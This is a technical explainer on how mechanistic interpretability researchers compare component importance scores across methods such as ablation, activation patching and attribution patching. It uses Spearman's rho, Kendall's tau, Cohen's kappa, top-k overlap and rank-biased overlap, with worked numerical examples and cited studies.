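# Comparing importance scores across methods with Spearman rank correlation and Cohen's kappa

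## Importance scores, circuits and why methods are compared

An importance score measures how much one part of a neural network contributes to something the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these scores to find the parts responsible for a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Different methods of calculating the scores often give different results for the same network and behaviour. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two methods agree in their ranking of the parts, and Cohen's kappa measures how closely they agree in their yes-or-no decisions about which parts the behaviour depends on.

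The differences can be large. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two scoring methods on five language models and six tasks. The two sets of scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation between them. For each task, they then picked the parts that most often scored highly under each method. Only about 23% of the parts picked under either method were picked under both.

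### Components and behaviours

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each usually containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for instance from an earlier name to the position where the model produces the next word. An MLP block works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all read from the residual stream, a running sum of vectors, and add their outputs to it. Because the outputs are added, a researcher can delete or replace a single one and still run the rest of the model. In this report, *component* means either an attention head or an MLP block.

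An importance score is also specific to a behaviour, which in practice is defined by a set of prompts and a metric. In indirect object identification, a much-studied case, the prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's raw output score for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

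### Four ways to score a component

The most direct method is ablation, which means removing the component and measuring how much worse the model does. In zero ablation, the researcher sets the component's output to zero, reruns the model and records the drop in the metric. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this to sixteen attention heads in a small physics classifier. The classifier separates jets (sprays of particles from a collision) that began with a top quark from jets that began with a light quark or a gluon. Zeroing the head they label L0H1 reduced the logit difference by 1.49 on average, the largest drop of the sixteen.

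Ablation takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every component on every prompt. Setting a component's output to zero also assumes that zero is a neutral value, but nothing in training makes it one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat a warning that zero may lie outside a component's normal range, so that zeroing the component breaks the model even when the component is unimportant. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over some reference prompts. The choice hardly mattered in Li and Subramani's experiments, where the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. However, they removed whole sets of components at a time, and the correlation could be lower for single components.

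Activation patching replaces a component's output with a more specific substitute, its output on a corrupted version of the prompt. The corrupted prompt has the same form as the clean one but a different answer. In the example above, changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves the model with no good reason to prefer Mary. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves every component's activation (its output on that run), then runs the model on the clean prompt with one component's activation swapped for the saved one. The component's score is the change in the metric, averaged over many prompt pairs.

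This too takes a forward pass per component per pair. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 156 components, so 1,000 prompt pairs need 156,000 patched runs. That is feasible for a model of this size, but not with finer units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching also measures importance relative to the corrupted prompt, so a component that does the same work on both prompts scores near zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. Like single-component ablation, patching intervenes on one component at a time, so two components that can substitute for each other may both look unimportant.

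Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each activation. For a component c,

score(c) = (activation of c on the corrupted prompt − activation of c on the clean prompt) · (slope of the metric at the clean activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give a score for every component on a prompt pair. The calculation assumes that the model's response is linear between the two activations. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can hide important components. The response may be nearly flat at the clean activation, so the gradient there is close to zero. Or a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, so that a small error in estimating either effect makes the estimated total many times too small.

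A constructed example shows the flat-stretch problem. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Activation patching gives the true effect, a fall of 1 in the metric. Attribution patching multiplies the activation difference of −3 by a slope of zero, so it gives the component a score of zero.

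Hanna and colleagues introduced a fix, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. They recommend five points. In Li and Subramani's formula, the points start at the corrupted end. If the activation moves evenly along the line, it takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 in the example. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4 and give a score of −1.2, close to the true value. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the clean end instead of the corrupted one and gives −0.6, so even a single method can produce different scores from the same model. EAP-IG needs a gradient computation at each point, but it still scores all components together. The "edge" in the name refers to the connections between components, which the method was originally used to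 score. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections. Li and Subramani apply the same idea to the components themselves.

Weight analysis uses no prompts. *Construct Validity*, a page of Mechanistic Validity's online framework for judging claims about circuits, defines a copying score for attention heads. The score is based on the product of the matrix that turns words into vectors, the head's value and output weights, and the matrix that turns vectors back into scores for words. This product is a table that pairs every word the head might attend to with every word it might promote. Dividing the entry that pairs a word with itself by the largest entry in its row gives a ratio for that word, and the copying score is the average ratio over the words that matter for the task. A head that copies the words it attends to will have a score close to 1.

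Computing the copying score takes some matrix multiplication and no forward passes. But it requires guessing in advance what the head does, and it ignores both where the head attends on real prompts and how the layers in between change the signal. The score is also undefined for MLP blocks, so a comparison with activation patching can include only the heads.

### From scores to a circuit

All of these methods give components scores, and few scores are exactly zero, so naming the components responsible for a behaviour requires a cut-off. The selected components form a *circuit*, and the choice to include or exclude each component is a *membership decision*. Rai and Ganguly ranked their sixteen heads by ablation score and took the top six. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components on each prompt and kept those selected on at least half of the prompts. Hanna and colleagues select by absolute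 score, so a component that works against the behaviour can enter the circuit; a cut-off on signed scores would exclude it.

Here, n is the number of components that both methods score, k is the number a method selects, and m is the overlap, the number that both select. The scores below are made up, with n = 6.

| Component | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
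| Head 3 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Head 4 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| MLP 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MLP 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With k = 2, both methods select heads 1 and 2, so m is 2 and the circuits are identical. With k = 3, method A adds head 3 and method B adds head 4, so m is still 2 but the circuits differ. Changing k does not change the scores or either method's ordering. Comparing orderings can therefore give a different result from comparing sets, and an overlap figure means little without its cut-off.

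Other settings also matter. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of defensible combinations of scoring objective, ablation type, corruption, metric and cut-off on GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index (shared parts divided by parts in either circuit) of 0.04. Some of this low overlap comes from differences in circuit size alone. Mahale's circuits have a median of 200 connections, but many have only 10. A circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside one of 200 has a Jaccard index of just 0.05, although the two do not contradict each other. Comparing circuits of equal k avoids this problem.

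The number of components, n, varies widely in practice. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so n = 156. Li and Subramani's five language models range from 234 components in Gemma 2 2B to 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, so a 10% cut-off selects about 24 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3 4B. In Rai and Ganguly's classifier, n is 16 and k is 6.

### Convergent validity and the two-part procedure

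Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* compares two methods by computing Spearman's correlation between their lists of scores and Cohen's kappa between their sets of membership decisions. With more than two methods, this is repeated for every pair and the results are arranged in a matrix. The framework is not fully consistent in its choice of statistics, since its *Construct Validity* page compares circuits with the Jaccard index instead. Kappa has the advantage of correcting for the overlap two methods would reach by chance.

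The procedure is based on *convergent validity*, an idea Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. It means agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. If activation patching and weight analysis pick out the same heads, the result is less likely to be a product of either method. This works only if the methods are substantially different. Mechanistic Validity counts activation patching and weight analysis as independent because one intervenes on a running model and the other reads fixed weights. It does not count zero and mean ablation as independent, since they share most of their assumptions. By the same reasoning, agreement between EAP-IG and activation patching is mainly a check on an approximation, because EAP-IG is designed to estimate what activation patching would give.

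Applied to circuits, another of Campbell and Fiske's criteria is that two methods should agree more about one circuit than a single method's results agree across different circuits. Li and Subramani's results don't meet this criterion. EAP-IG and relevance patching, a gradient method with modified rules for the backward pass, produced circuits for the same task with a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56. One reading is that the choice of method shapes these circuits more than the task does. But the components that the EAP-IG circuits share are mostly MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani suspect do general work that every task needs, so some of the overlap between tasks may come from the models rather than the method.

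Two methods can disagree even when both work properly. In Rai and Ganguly's classifier, removing head L1H3 lowers the logit difference by 1.47, the largest drop after L0H1's. When they instead patched the head's clean activation into a corrupted run, a variant of activation patching, its effect was negative. They explain this by saying that L1H3 relays a signal from an earlier head and does nothing useful when that signal is missing. The size of the negative effect means little, because the score is divided by the change that the corruption made to the average logit difference, and that change was very small. The relay explanation is still plausible, and if it is correct, both methods are right about different things.

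### Agreement, reliability and faithfulness

Agreement between two methods is separate from the *reliability* of each, which is how well a method's scores match its own scores on a fresh sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each importance score as an estimate of an average over all the prompts one might have used. An estimate from a finite sample changes with the sample, and applying a cut-off can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the circuit. Two methods can therefore disagree on a few dozen prompts even if they would agree given unlimited prompts.

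A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour without relying on the rest of the model. To test this, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts. They then rescale the metric so that 1 is the whole model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. This test compares a circuit with the model rather than with another method's results, and neither faithfulness nor agreement between methods guarantees the other. Plain attribution patching finds circuits whose components overlap heavily with those that researchers had identified by hand, but Hanna and colleagues found that some of its circuits were unfaithful.

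The physics classifier is the opposite case. Rai and Ganguly switched off every head outside their six-head circuit. The AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet, was then 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. They also tried 200 random sets of six heads, and eight did at least as well. Two methods could therefore select quite different heads, giving a low kappa, even though both circuits classify jets nearly as well as the full model.

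## Computing Spearman's correlation between two sets of scores

Spearman's correlation, written rho, is the linear (Pearson) correlation of two lists of ranks. Its lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when one ordering is the reverse of the other. To compute it, a researcher lines up the two lists of scores, decides whether the sign of a score should count, turns the scores into ranks and correlates the ranks. Standard software does the last two steps in a single call, but the researcher has to do the first two, and they can change the result a great deal.

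### Lining up the lists

Each list needs one score per component, for the same components. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) notes that rho only works for lists of the same size. If one method cannot score some components, they must be dropped from both lists. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of head score in 17 language models and leaves a head out of any comparison in which either of its two scores is undefined.

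The removal has to happen before the ranking, because a component's rank depends on what else is in the list. A head that is 10th among all 156 components of GPT-2 small might be 4th among the 144 heads. Filling the gaps with zeros would be worse than removing those components, since a zero means that the effect was measured and none was found.

Both sets of scores must also use the same sign convention. The attribution patching formula in the previous section gives a necessary component a negative score, because swapping in the corrupted activation lowers the metric. An ablation score recorded as a drop in the metric is positive for the same component. Two methods that agree perfectly apart from sign would then have a rho of −1, which multiplying one set of scores by −1 corrects.

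### Signed scores or magnitudes

Some components work against the behaviour. A head that strongly suppresses the right answer comes last in a ranking by signed score but first in a ranking by magnitude. Suppose eight heads have the scores 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.90. Ranking them by magnitude instead of signed score moves the last head to first place and the other seven down by one, so the rho between the two rankings is only 0.33. Correlating one method's signed scores with another method's magnitudes can therefore give a low rho even when the methods agree.

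Whether to rank components by signed score or by magnitude depends on the research question. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has separate measures for two purposes for which researchers use circuits. Some researchers want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the second measure suits attempts to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour. By the same logic, signed ranks suit questions about which components promote the behaviour, and magnitudes suit questions about which components are involved in it.

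Using magnitudes discards the sign of each score. This would hide, for instance, the change of sign between ablation and patching in Rai and Ganguly's head L1H3. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to MIB's second measure on related grounds. That measure builds circuits from absolute scores and then checks how closely each circuit's performance matches the full model's. When a method correctly detects a harmful component, the component is included in the circuit and reduces its performance, which lowers the method's score. Rho avoids this problem because it has no performance term, but rho computed on magnitudes still doesn't reward a method for getting the sign right.

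Once the scores exist, computing rho for both the signed scores and their magnitudes takes very little extra computation. If rho is high for magnitudes and low for signed scores, the methods mostly rank the same components as having large effects but differ on the direction of those effects.

### Ranks and the formula

The largest score gets rank 1. Components with equal scores share the average of the ranks they would have filled, so two components tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. If R is a component's rank under method A and S its rank under method B, then

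rho = Σ(R − mean R)(S − mean S) / √[Σ(R − mean R)² · Σ(S − mean S)²]

where each sum runs over all n components. When neither list has ties, this reduces to a shortcut that needs only d, the difference between a component's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is a constructed example with eight heads.

| Head | Rank under A | Rank under B | d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
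| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, and n(n² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504, so rho is 1 − 60/504 = 0.881.

### Why the shortcut fails with ties

The shortcut assumes that both lists contain exactly the whole numbers from 1 to n. The derivation in *Multivariate Spearman's rho for aggregating ranks using copulas* (2014) shows that this makes the two sums of squares under the root equal. Each is n(n² − 1)/12, whatever the scores were. Ties violate this assumption. A group of t tied components lowers its list's sum of squares by t(t² − 1)/12, but the shortcut still divides by the original amount.

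The scoring methods in the previous section rarely produce a score of exactly zero, but other methods do. Mask learning, for instance, trains an on-off weight for each component and penalizes leaving components on, which can push most of the weights to zero. Having many zeros is also a problem for lists that keep scores only for the components in a circuit and set the rest to zero.

In another constructed example, method A gives non-zero scores only to heads 1 and 2 out of eight, and method B only to heads 3 and 4. The six zeros in each list share the rank 5.5. The squared differences are 20.25, 12.25, 20.25 and 12.25 for the first four heads and zero for the rest, which add up to 65. The shortcut gives a rho of 0.23. The full formula gives −0.33, which makes more sense for two methods that pick out entirely different heads.

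Breaking the ties arbitrarily is even worse. If a program ranks tied components by their position in the list, heads 5 to 8 get ranks 5 to 8 under both methods, and rho is 0.81. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the order in which the researcher listed the heads.

### Kendall's tau

Some researchers report Kendall's tau instead of rho. Tau measures how consistently two methods order each pair of components. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. The eight heads in the worked example form 28 pairs, and method B reverses four of them (1 and 2, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, 6 and 8), so tau is (24 − 4)/28 = 0.714.

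The same two lists therefore have a rho of 0.881 and a tau of 0.714. If anything above 0.8 counts as strong agreement, they qualify on rho but not on tau, so any threshold has to be stated for a specific coefficient. No fixed formula converts one coefficient to the other. Rho squares the rank differences, so a single component that moves a long way lowers rho more than tau. In the example with the suppressing head, the signed and magnitude rankings have a rho of 0.33 but a tau of 0.50, because moving one head from last place to first reverses only seven pairs.

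### What rho ignores

Rho uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying one method's scores by 1,000, adding a constant, or taking logarithms of positive scores leaves it unchanged. This makes it useful for comparing methods with different units, such as the copying score and activation patching. Rho measures how closely their rankings of the heads agree, even though it would be meaningless to check whether the scores themselves are equal.

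Some methods produce scores that are meaningful only as an ordering. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a mask that learns which components to keep at every circuit size. Adding a constant to all of the resulting scores does not change the mask, so they interpret the scores as an ordering and use rho to compare it with the rankings from other methods. Taking magnitudes of such scores would be a mistake. If three components score 3, 1 and −2, the third has the second-largest magnitude. Adding 2 to every score gives 5, 3 and 0, which keeps the ordering but gives the third component the smallest magnitude.

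Because rho does not depend on units, even a rho of 1 does not show that two methods agree on the size of any effect. Researchers who care about size often report Pearson's correlation of the raw scores next to rho. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports both for attribution patching and activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rho of 0.972. In π0.5, Pearson's correlation was 0.089 and rho was 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. Leaving out one kind of change to the inputs raised rho in π0.5 to 0.251 but raised Pearson's correlation only to 0.097. This may mean that the orderings agree a little better on the remaining inputs, but the evidence is weak because the new rho was still not significant at the 5% level.

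Pearson's correlation can also be much higher than Spearman's rho. Pinier and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rho of 0.60. The methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. A few heads with large effects can dominate Pearson's correlation, whereas rho counts all 5,120 heads equally, including the many that barely matter. They conclude that attribution patching is good enough for selecting the top heads in this model, but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

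Pearson's correlation does not establish agreement in size either, although both of these papers describe it that way. If attribution patching reported every effect at twice its true size, its Pearson correlation with activation patching would still be 1. Agreement in size has to be measured from the differences between the scores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this by reporting the percentage error of attribution patching and several corrected versions. This comparison only makes sense when both methods estimate the same quantity in the same units, as attribution patching and activation patching do.

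### Averaging before or after correlating

Most methods produce a separate score for each component on each prompt. A researcher can average each method's scores over the prompts and compute one rho from the averages, which tests whether the methods agree about which components matter for the behaviour overall. The researcher can instead compute a rho on each prompt and average the rhos, which tests whether the methods agree about individual prompts.

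The answers can be complete opposites. In this constructed example, two methods score four heads on two prompts.

| Head | A, prompt 1 | A, prompt 2 | B, prompt 1 | B, prompt 2 | Average (same for A and B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The two methods rank in opposite orders on each prompt, so the average of the two rhos is −1. Averaged over the prompts, the two methods' scores are identical, so the rho between them is 1.

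Two methods can also agree on every prompt but disagree once their scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose both methods rank three heads 1, 2, 3 on one prompt and 3, 2, 1 on another. Method A's scores are ten times larger on the first prompt, and method B's are ten times larger on the second. Rho is 1 on each prompt, but A's averages have the same order as the first prompt's scores and B's have the same order as the second's, so the averaged scores have a rho of −1.

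Both orders appear in published work. Pinier and colleagues average a head's effect over trials and then rank the heads. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, correlates on single examples. The study covers two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Nadaf took one pair of answers, one preferred and one worse, from each of three categories. For each pair, Nadaf correlated the magnitude of 64 components' direct contributions to the reward with the magnitude of their effects under patching. In Skywork the three rhos were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM they were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, with a mean of −0.027.

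Nadaf concludes that the direct contributions do not predict causal importance, which is right for these six examples. But six single-pair correlations cannot show whether contributions and patching effects would correlate after averaging over hundreds of pairs. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment tests specific examples, not the population they came from.

A claim about a circuit normally concerns a behaviour across many prompts, so averaging the scores first is usually better. If the comparison uses magnitudes, it also matters whether they are taken before or after averaging. A head with an effect of 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half has an average score of zero but an average magnitude of 0.5. Taking the magnitude after averaging would rank this head near the bottom, while taking it before averaging could rank it near the top.

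### Rho and averaged ranks

Another option is to rank the components on each prompt and average the ranks, which stops a prompt with unusually large scores from dominating. In *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2017) give a mathematical reason to pair this kind of averaging with rho. They study algorithms that rank the input variables of a prediction problem by usefulness, but the algebra is the same for components.

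They run one algorithm on several bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the same data, and obtain a full ranking without ties from each. Their measure of stability is the average rho over all pairs of rankings. They prove that

average rho = 1 − (average variance of an item's rank) / ((n² − 1)/12)

So the average rho also measures how much a typical item's rank changes from sample to sample. It is 1 if no rank ever changes, and its expected value is 0 for any n if the rankings are random.

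The main result concerns the ranking obtained by averaging. It assumes that a true ranking exists and measures error as the average squared distance from the true ranks. Under those assumptions,

error of the averaged ranks = average error of the separate rankings − (1 − rho*)(n² − 1)/12

where rho* is the average rho when each ranking is also paired with itself. The last term is never negative, so the averaged ranks are at least as accurate as the separate rankings are on average. Rho is the natural measure of stability here because the size of the improvement depends on it directly. In a simulation with 20 variables and 30 data points, the separate rankings had an average error of 46.0 and the averaged ranks had an error of 29.5, with a rho* of 0.505. With 10,000 data points rho* was 0.989, and averaging lowered the error only from 0.52 to 0.149.

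The identity also holds for two rankings from different methods. In the worked example with eight heads, rho* is (1 + 0.881)/2 = 0.940, so averaging the two methods' ranks gives an error about 0.31 below the mean of their separate errors, whatever the true ranking is. This reduction is meaningful only if both methods estimate the same true ranking. That assumption is reasonable for one method applied to two samples of prompts, but much less so for ablation and weight analysis, which may measure different things.

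Two methods with the same bias can agree closely while both are wrong, so the result also does not make a high rho evidence of accuracy. For a given average error, averaging the two methods' scores helps more when rho is lower.

Nogueira and colleagues also show that averaging makes ranks more stable. If K independent rankings have a stability of Φ, their averaged ranks have a stability of 1 − (1 − Φ)/K, so ten rankings with a stability of 0.5 reach 0.95. This formula compares the variance of the averaged ranks with the spread of a single ranking, so the 0.95 is not the rho between two averaged rankings. Averaging shrinks the variance even when there is no real order to find. Ten random rankings get a stability of 0.9 by this formula, although sorting the components by their averaged ranks would still give a random order.

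## When unimportant components decide the correlation

Spearman's rho gives every rank the same weight. Moving a head from 1st place to 11th adds 100 to the sum of squared rank differences, and so does moving one from 121st to 131st. Most heads have little effect on any given behaviour, so most of the ranks belong to components that no researcher would put in a circuit. Rho can therefore be low even when two methods agree about the important components, or high even when they disagree.

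### Three constructed cases

The cases below are arithmetic, not findings. Each compares methods A and B on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, with no ties.

Two of the cases contain random orderings. If both methods put the same m heads in the same m consecutive ranks, but in unrelated orders, those heads add (m³ − m)/6 to Σd² on average. By the shortcut formula, this lowers the expected rho by (m³ − m)/(n³ − n).

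Suppose the methods rank the same 20 heads at the top in the same order, and put the other 124 in unrelated orders. The expected rho is

1 − (124³ − 124)/(144³ − 144) = 1 − 1,906,500/2,985,840 = 0.36.

The two methods would produce identical circuits at any size up to 20 heads, even though a rho of 0.36 looks like weak agreement. Li and Subramani's two methods also had a mean rho of 0.36 but selected mostly different parts, so you can't tell from rho alone whether two methods select the same parts.

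Suppose method B gives the same ranking as method A, except that the heads in places 1 to 10 are swapped with the heads in places 11 to 20. Twenty heads move ten places each, so Σd² is 2,000 and rho is 1 − 12,000/2,985,840 = 0.996, even though the two top-10 circuits have no head in common.

In the last case, both methods rank the 72 heads in the later layers above the 72 in the earlier layers, but their orders within each half are unrelated. The expected rho is 1 − 2(72³ − 72)/(144³ − 144) = 0.75. The top-10 circuits would share 1.4 heads on average, compared with 0.7 for two completely random rankings.

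### Depth and component type

The 0.75 comes entirely from depth, which is a confounder. Both sets of scores depend on it, so they correlate even if they have nothing else in common. With two equal halves, rho is 0.75 plus a quarter of the average rho within the halves, so it would still be 0.5 even if method B reversed A's order within each half.

Rho rises further when the methods agree more finely about depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. If both methods ranked every head in a later layer above every head in an earlier one, and ordered the heads within each layer at random, the expected rho would be 0.993. Real scores don't separate the layers this cleanly, but a weaker trend that both methods share will still raise rho.

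Component type can have a similar effect. Suppose both methods rank the 156 components of GPT-2 small at random, except that they put all 12 MLP blocks above every head. The expected rho is only 0.21, because 12 components are a small part of the list, but the two top-12 circuits are identical. Looking only at the top of the rankings would make this problem worse.

The remedy is to compute rho separately within each layer or component type. For GPT-2 small, this gives 12 rhos for the heads, one per layer, and a single rho across layers for the MLP blocks, since each layer has only one. A researcher can also measure how far the methods agree about depth by averaging each method's head scores by layer and correlating the 12 averages. In the example with two halves, the rho within each half would be near zero, showing that the methods agreed only about depth.

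Within-layer rhos are noisy because each one is computed from only 12 heads. The rho between two random orderings of 12 heads has a standard deviation of 0.30. In a layer where no head matters, rho mostly measures the order of tiny scores, so including that layer in an average can hide agreement in other layers. Within-layer rhos also exclude agreement about depth, which is important when a behaviour really does depend on late heads and both methods score those heads highly.

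Some methods separate layers and types when calculating scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) group a model's parts by layer and type, look for gradient directions that recur across paraphrased prompts, and divide each group's signal among its members. They adjust for the number of parameters so that a large MLP matrix doesn't score highly just because of its size. When they compare tasks, they also divide each score by the highest score for the same type. This supports treating layers and types as natural groups, although Zhang and colleagues use them to build scores, not to test agreement between methods. Computing rho within groups has the advantage of leaving the original scores unchanged.

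### Attribution patching against activation patching

Zhang and Wang report a case where rank correlation and top-of-list agreement diverge. They treat activation patching as the correct answer and test how closely attribution patching reproduces it. They use models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and three tasks: indirect object identification, factual recall, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to continue a range of years with a later year.

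They average the magnitude of each head's score over the prompts, rank all the heads, and compute Kendall's tau between the rankings. Tau ranges from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on indirect object identification to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. These tau values can't be compared directly with the rhos above.

For GPT-2 small, attribution patching finds 93% of the ten most important heads on indirect object identification but only 50% on Greater-Than, even though tau is lower on indirect object identification (0.57) than on Greater-Than (0.69). A researcher who wants a ten-head circuit therefore has more reason to trust attribution patching on indirect object identification, although tau alone suggests the opposite.

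Attribution patching can misrank important heads. L4H11 helps GPT-2 small detect repeated words. On indirect object identification, activation patching gives it a score of 0.765 and ranks it 7th of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives it 0.174, less than a quarter of its true effect, and ranks it 27th. A circuit made of the heads that attribution patching ranks highest would wrongly leave out L4H11 at any size from 7 to 26 heads.

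This error alone would hardly affect the correlation. One head would move down 20 places and 20 others would move up by one, so Σd² would be 420, rho would be 0.9992, and tau would be 0.996.

One correction that Zhang and Wang test adds a term for how the metric's slope changes between the two activations. It raises L4H11's score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The table shows how the correction affects the whole ranking.

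| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | Attribution patching | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| Overlap of top 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Overlap of top 15 | 93% | 100% |
| Overlap of top 20 | 95% | 100% |
| Overlap of top 26 | 96% | 100% |

The correction did not change tau, but it removed every error from the tested circuits, which had 15 to 26 heads. This is a favourable example with only 50 prompts, but it shows that a real improvement can leave the overall correlation unchanged.

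The 80% in the table differs from the 93% given earlier for the top ten heads, although the model and task are the same. Two lists of ten can only overlap by a multiple of 10%, so the 93% is presumably an average of the overlaps on individual prompts, while the 80% comes from averaging the scores over prompts before comparing the lists.

The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and a tau of 0.568 means that the two methods order about 2,220 of them differently. If the top-20 lists share 19 heads, fewer than 350 of those 2,220 pairs can involve a head from either list. The other 1,900 or so are pairs of heads that neither method would put in a 20-head circuit. This assumes that the tau and the overlap describe the same scores.

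### Errors at the cut-off

A circuit depends only on which components are above the cut-off. With k = 10, a head ranked 1st by one method and 9th by the other is in both circuits, despite the eight-place difference. A head ranked 10th by one and 11th by the other is in only one circuit. In rho, the first difference counts 64 times as much as the second.

The difference between 10th and 11th place can still be trivial, because the two heads may have almost the same score. L4H11's attribution patching score was far too low for it to be a close call. When two circuits differ, the scores of the heads that appear in only one of them help show how serious the disagreement is. It is minor if both methods put such a head close to the cut-off, but it needs explaining if one method gives the head a large effect and the other almost none.

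For attribution patching, Zhang and Wang offer a way to find suspect scores that takes little compute. They divide the size of the correction term by the size of the original estimate and flag any component whose ratio is above 0.3. L4H11's ratio was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose scores were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The flag is therefore more useful for choosing which heads to check with activation patching than for rejecting scores outright.

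### Overlap at several values of k

The simplest alternative to rho is the fraction of the top k components that two methods share, computed for several values of k. The user has to choose these values. Ideally, they do so before seeing the results and include any circuit size the research will use. In the constructed case where B swaps two groups of ten heads, the overlap is 0% at k = 10 and 100% at k = 20.

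Overlap also rises with k by chance alone. Two random rankings of 144 heads share, on average, 7% of their top 10 and 50% of their top 72. The next section corrects for this.

Overlap also ignores the order of the components above the cut-off. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* illustrates this with simulated rankings of 2,000 items, in which the top 600 are always the same items but in random order. A measure based only on membership gives these rankings a perfect score. The paper proposes a measure that converts ranks into weights, with the largest at the top, and compares the weights, which gives slightly more than 0.90. Whether the lower score is better depends on the purpose, since the order inside a circuit doesn't affect which components belong to it.

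### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, combines the overlaps at every depth into one number. If A(d) is the fraction of the top d components that the two methods share, then

RBO = (1 − p) · [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The user chooses the persistence parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) explains p as the probability of continuing to the next rank. Someone who reads down the list and stops with probability 1 − p after each item reads 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 50 for p = 0.98. A sensible choice of p makes this number close to the circuit size of interest.

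When B swaps two groups of ten heads, RBO is 0.25 with p = 0.9 and 0.76 with p = 0.98, so an RBO cannot be interpreted without its p.

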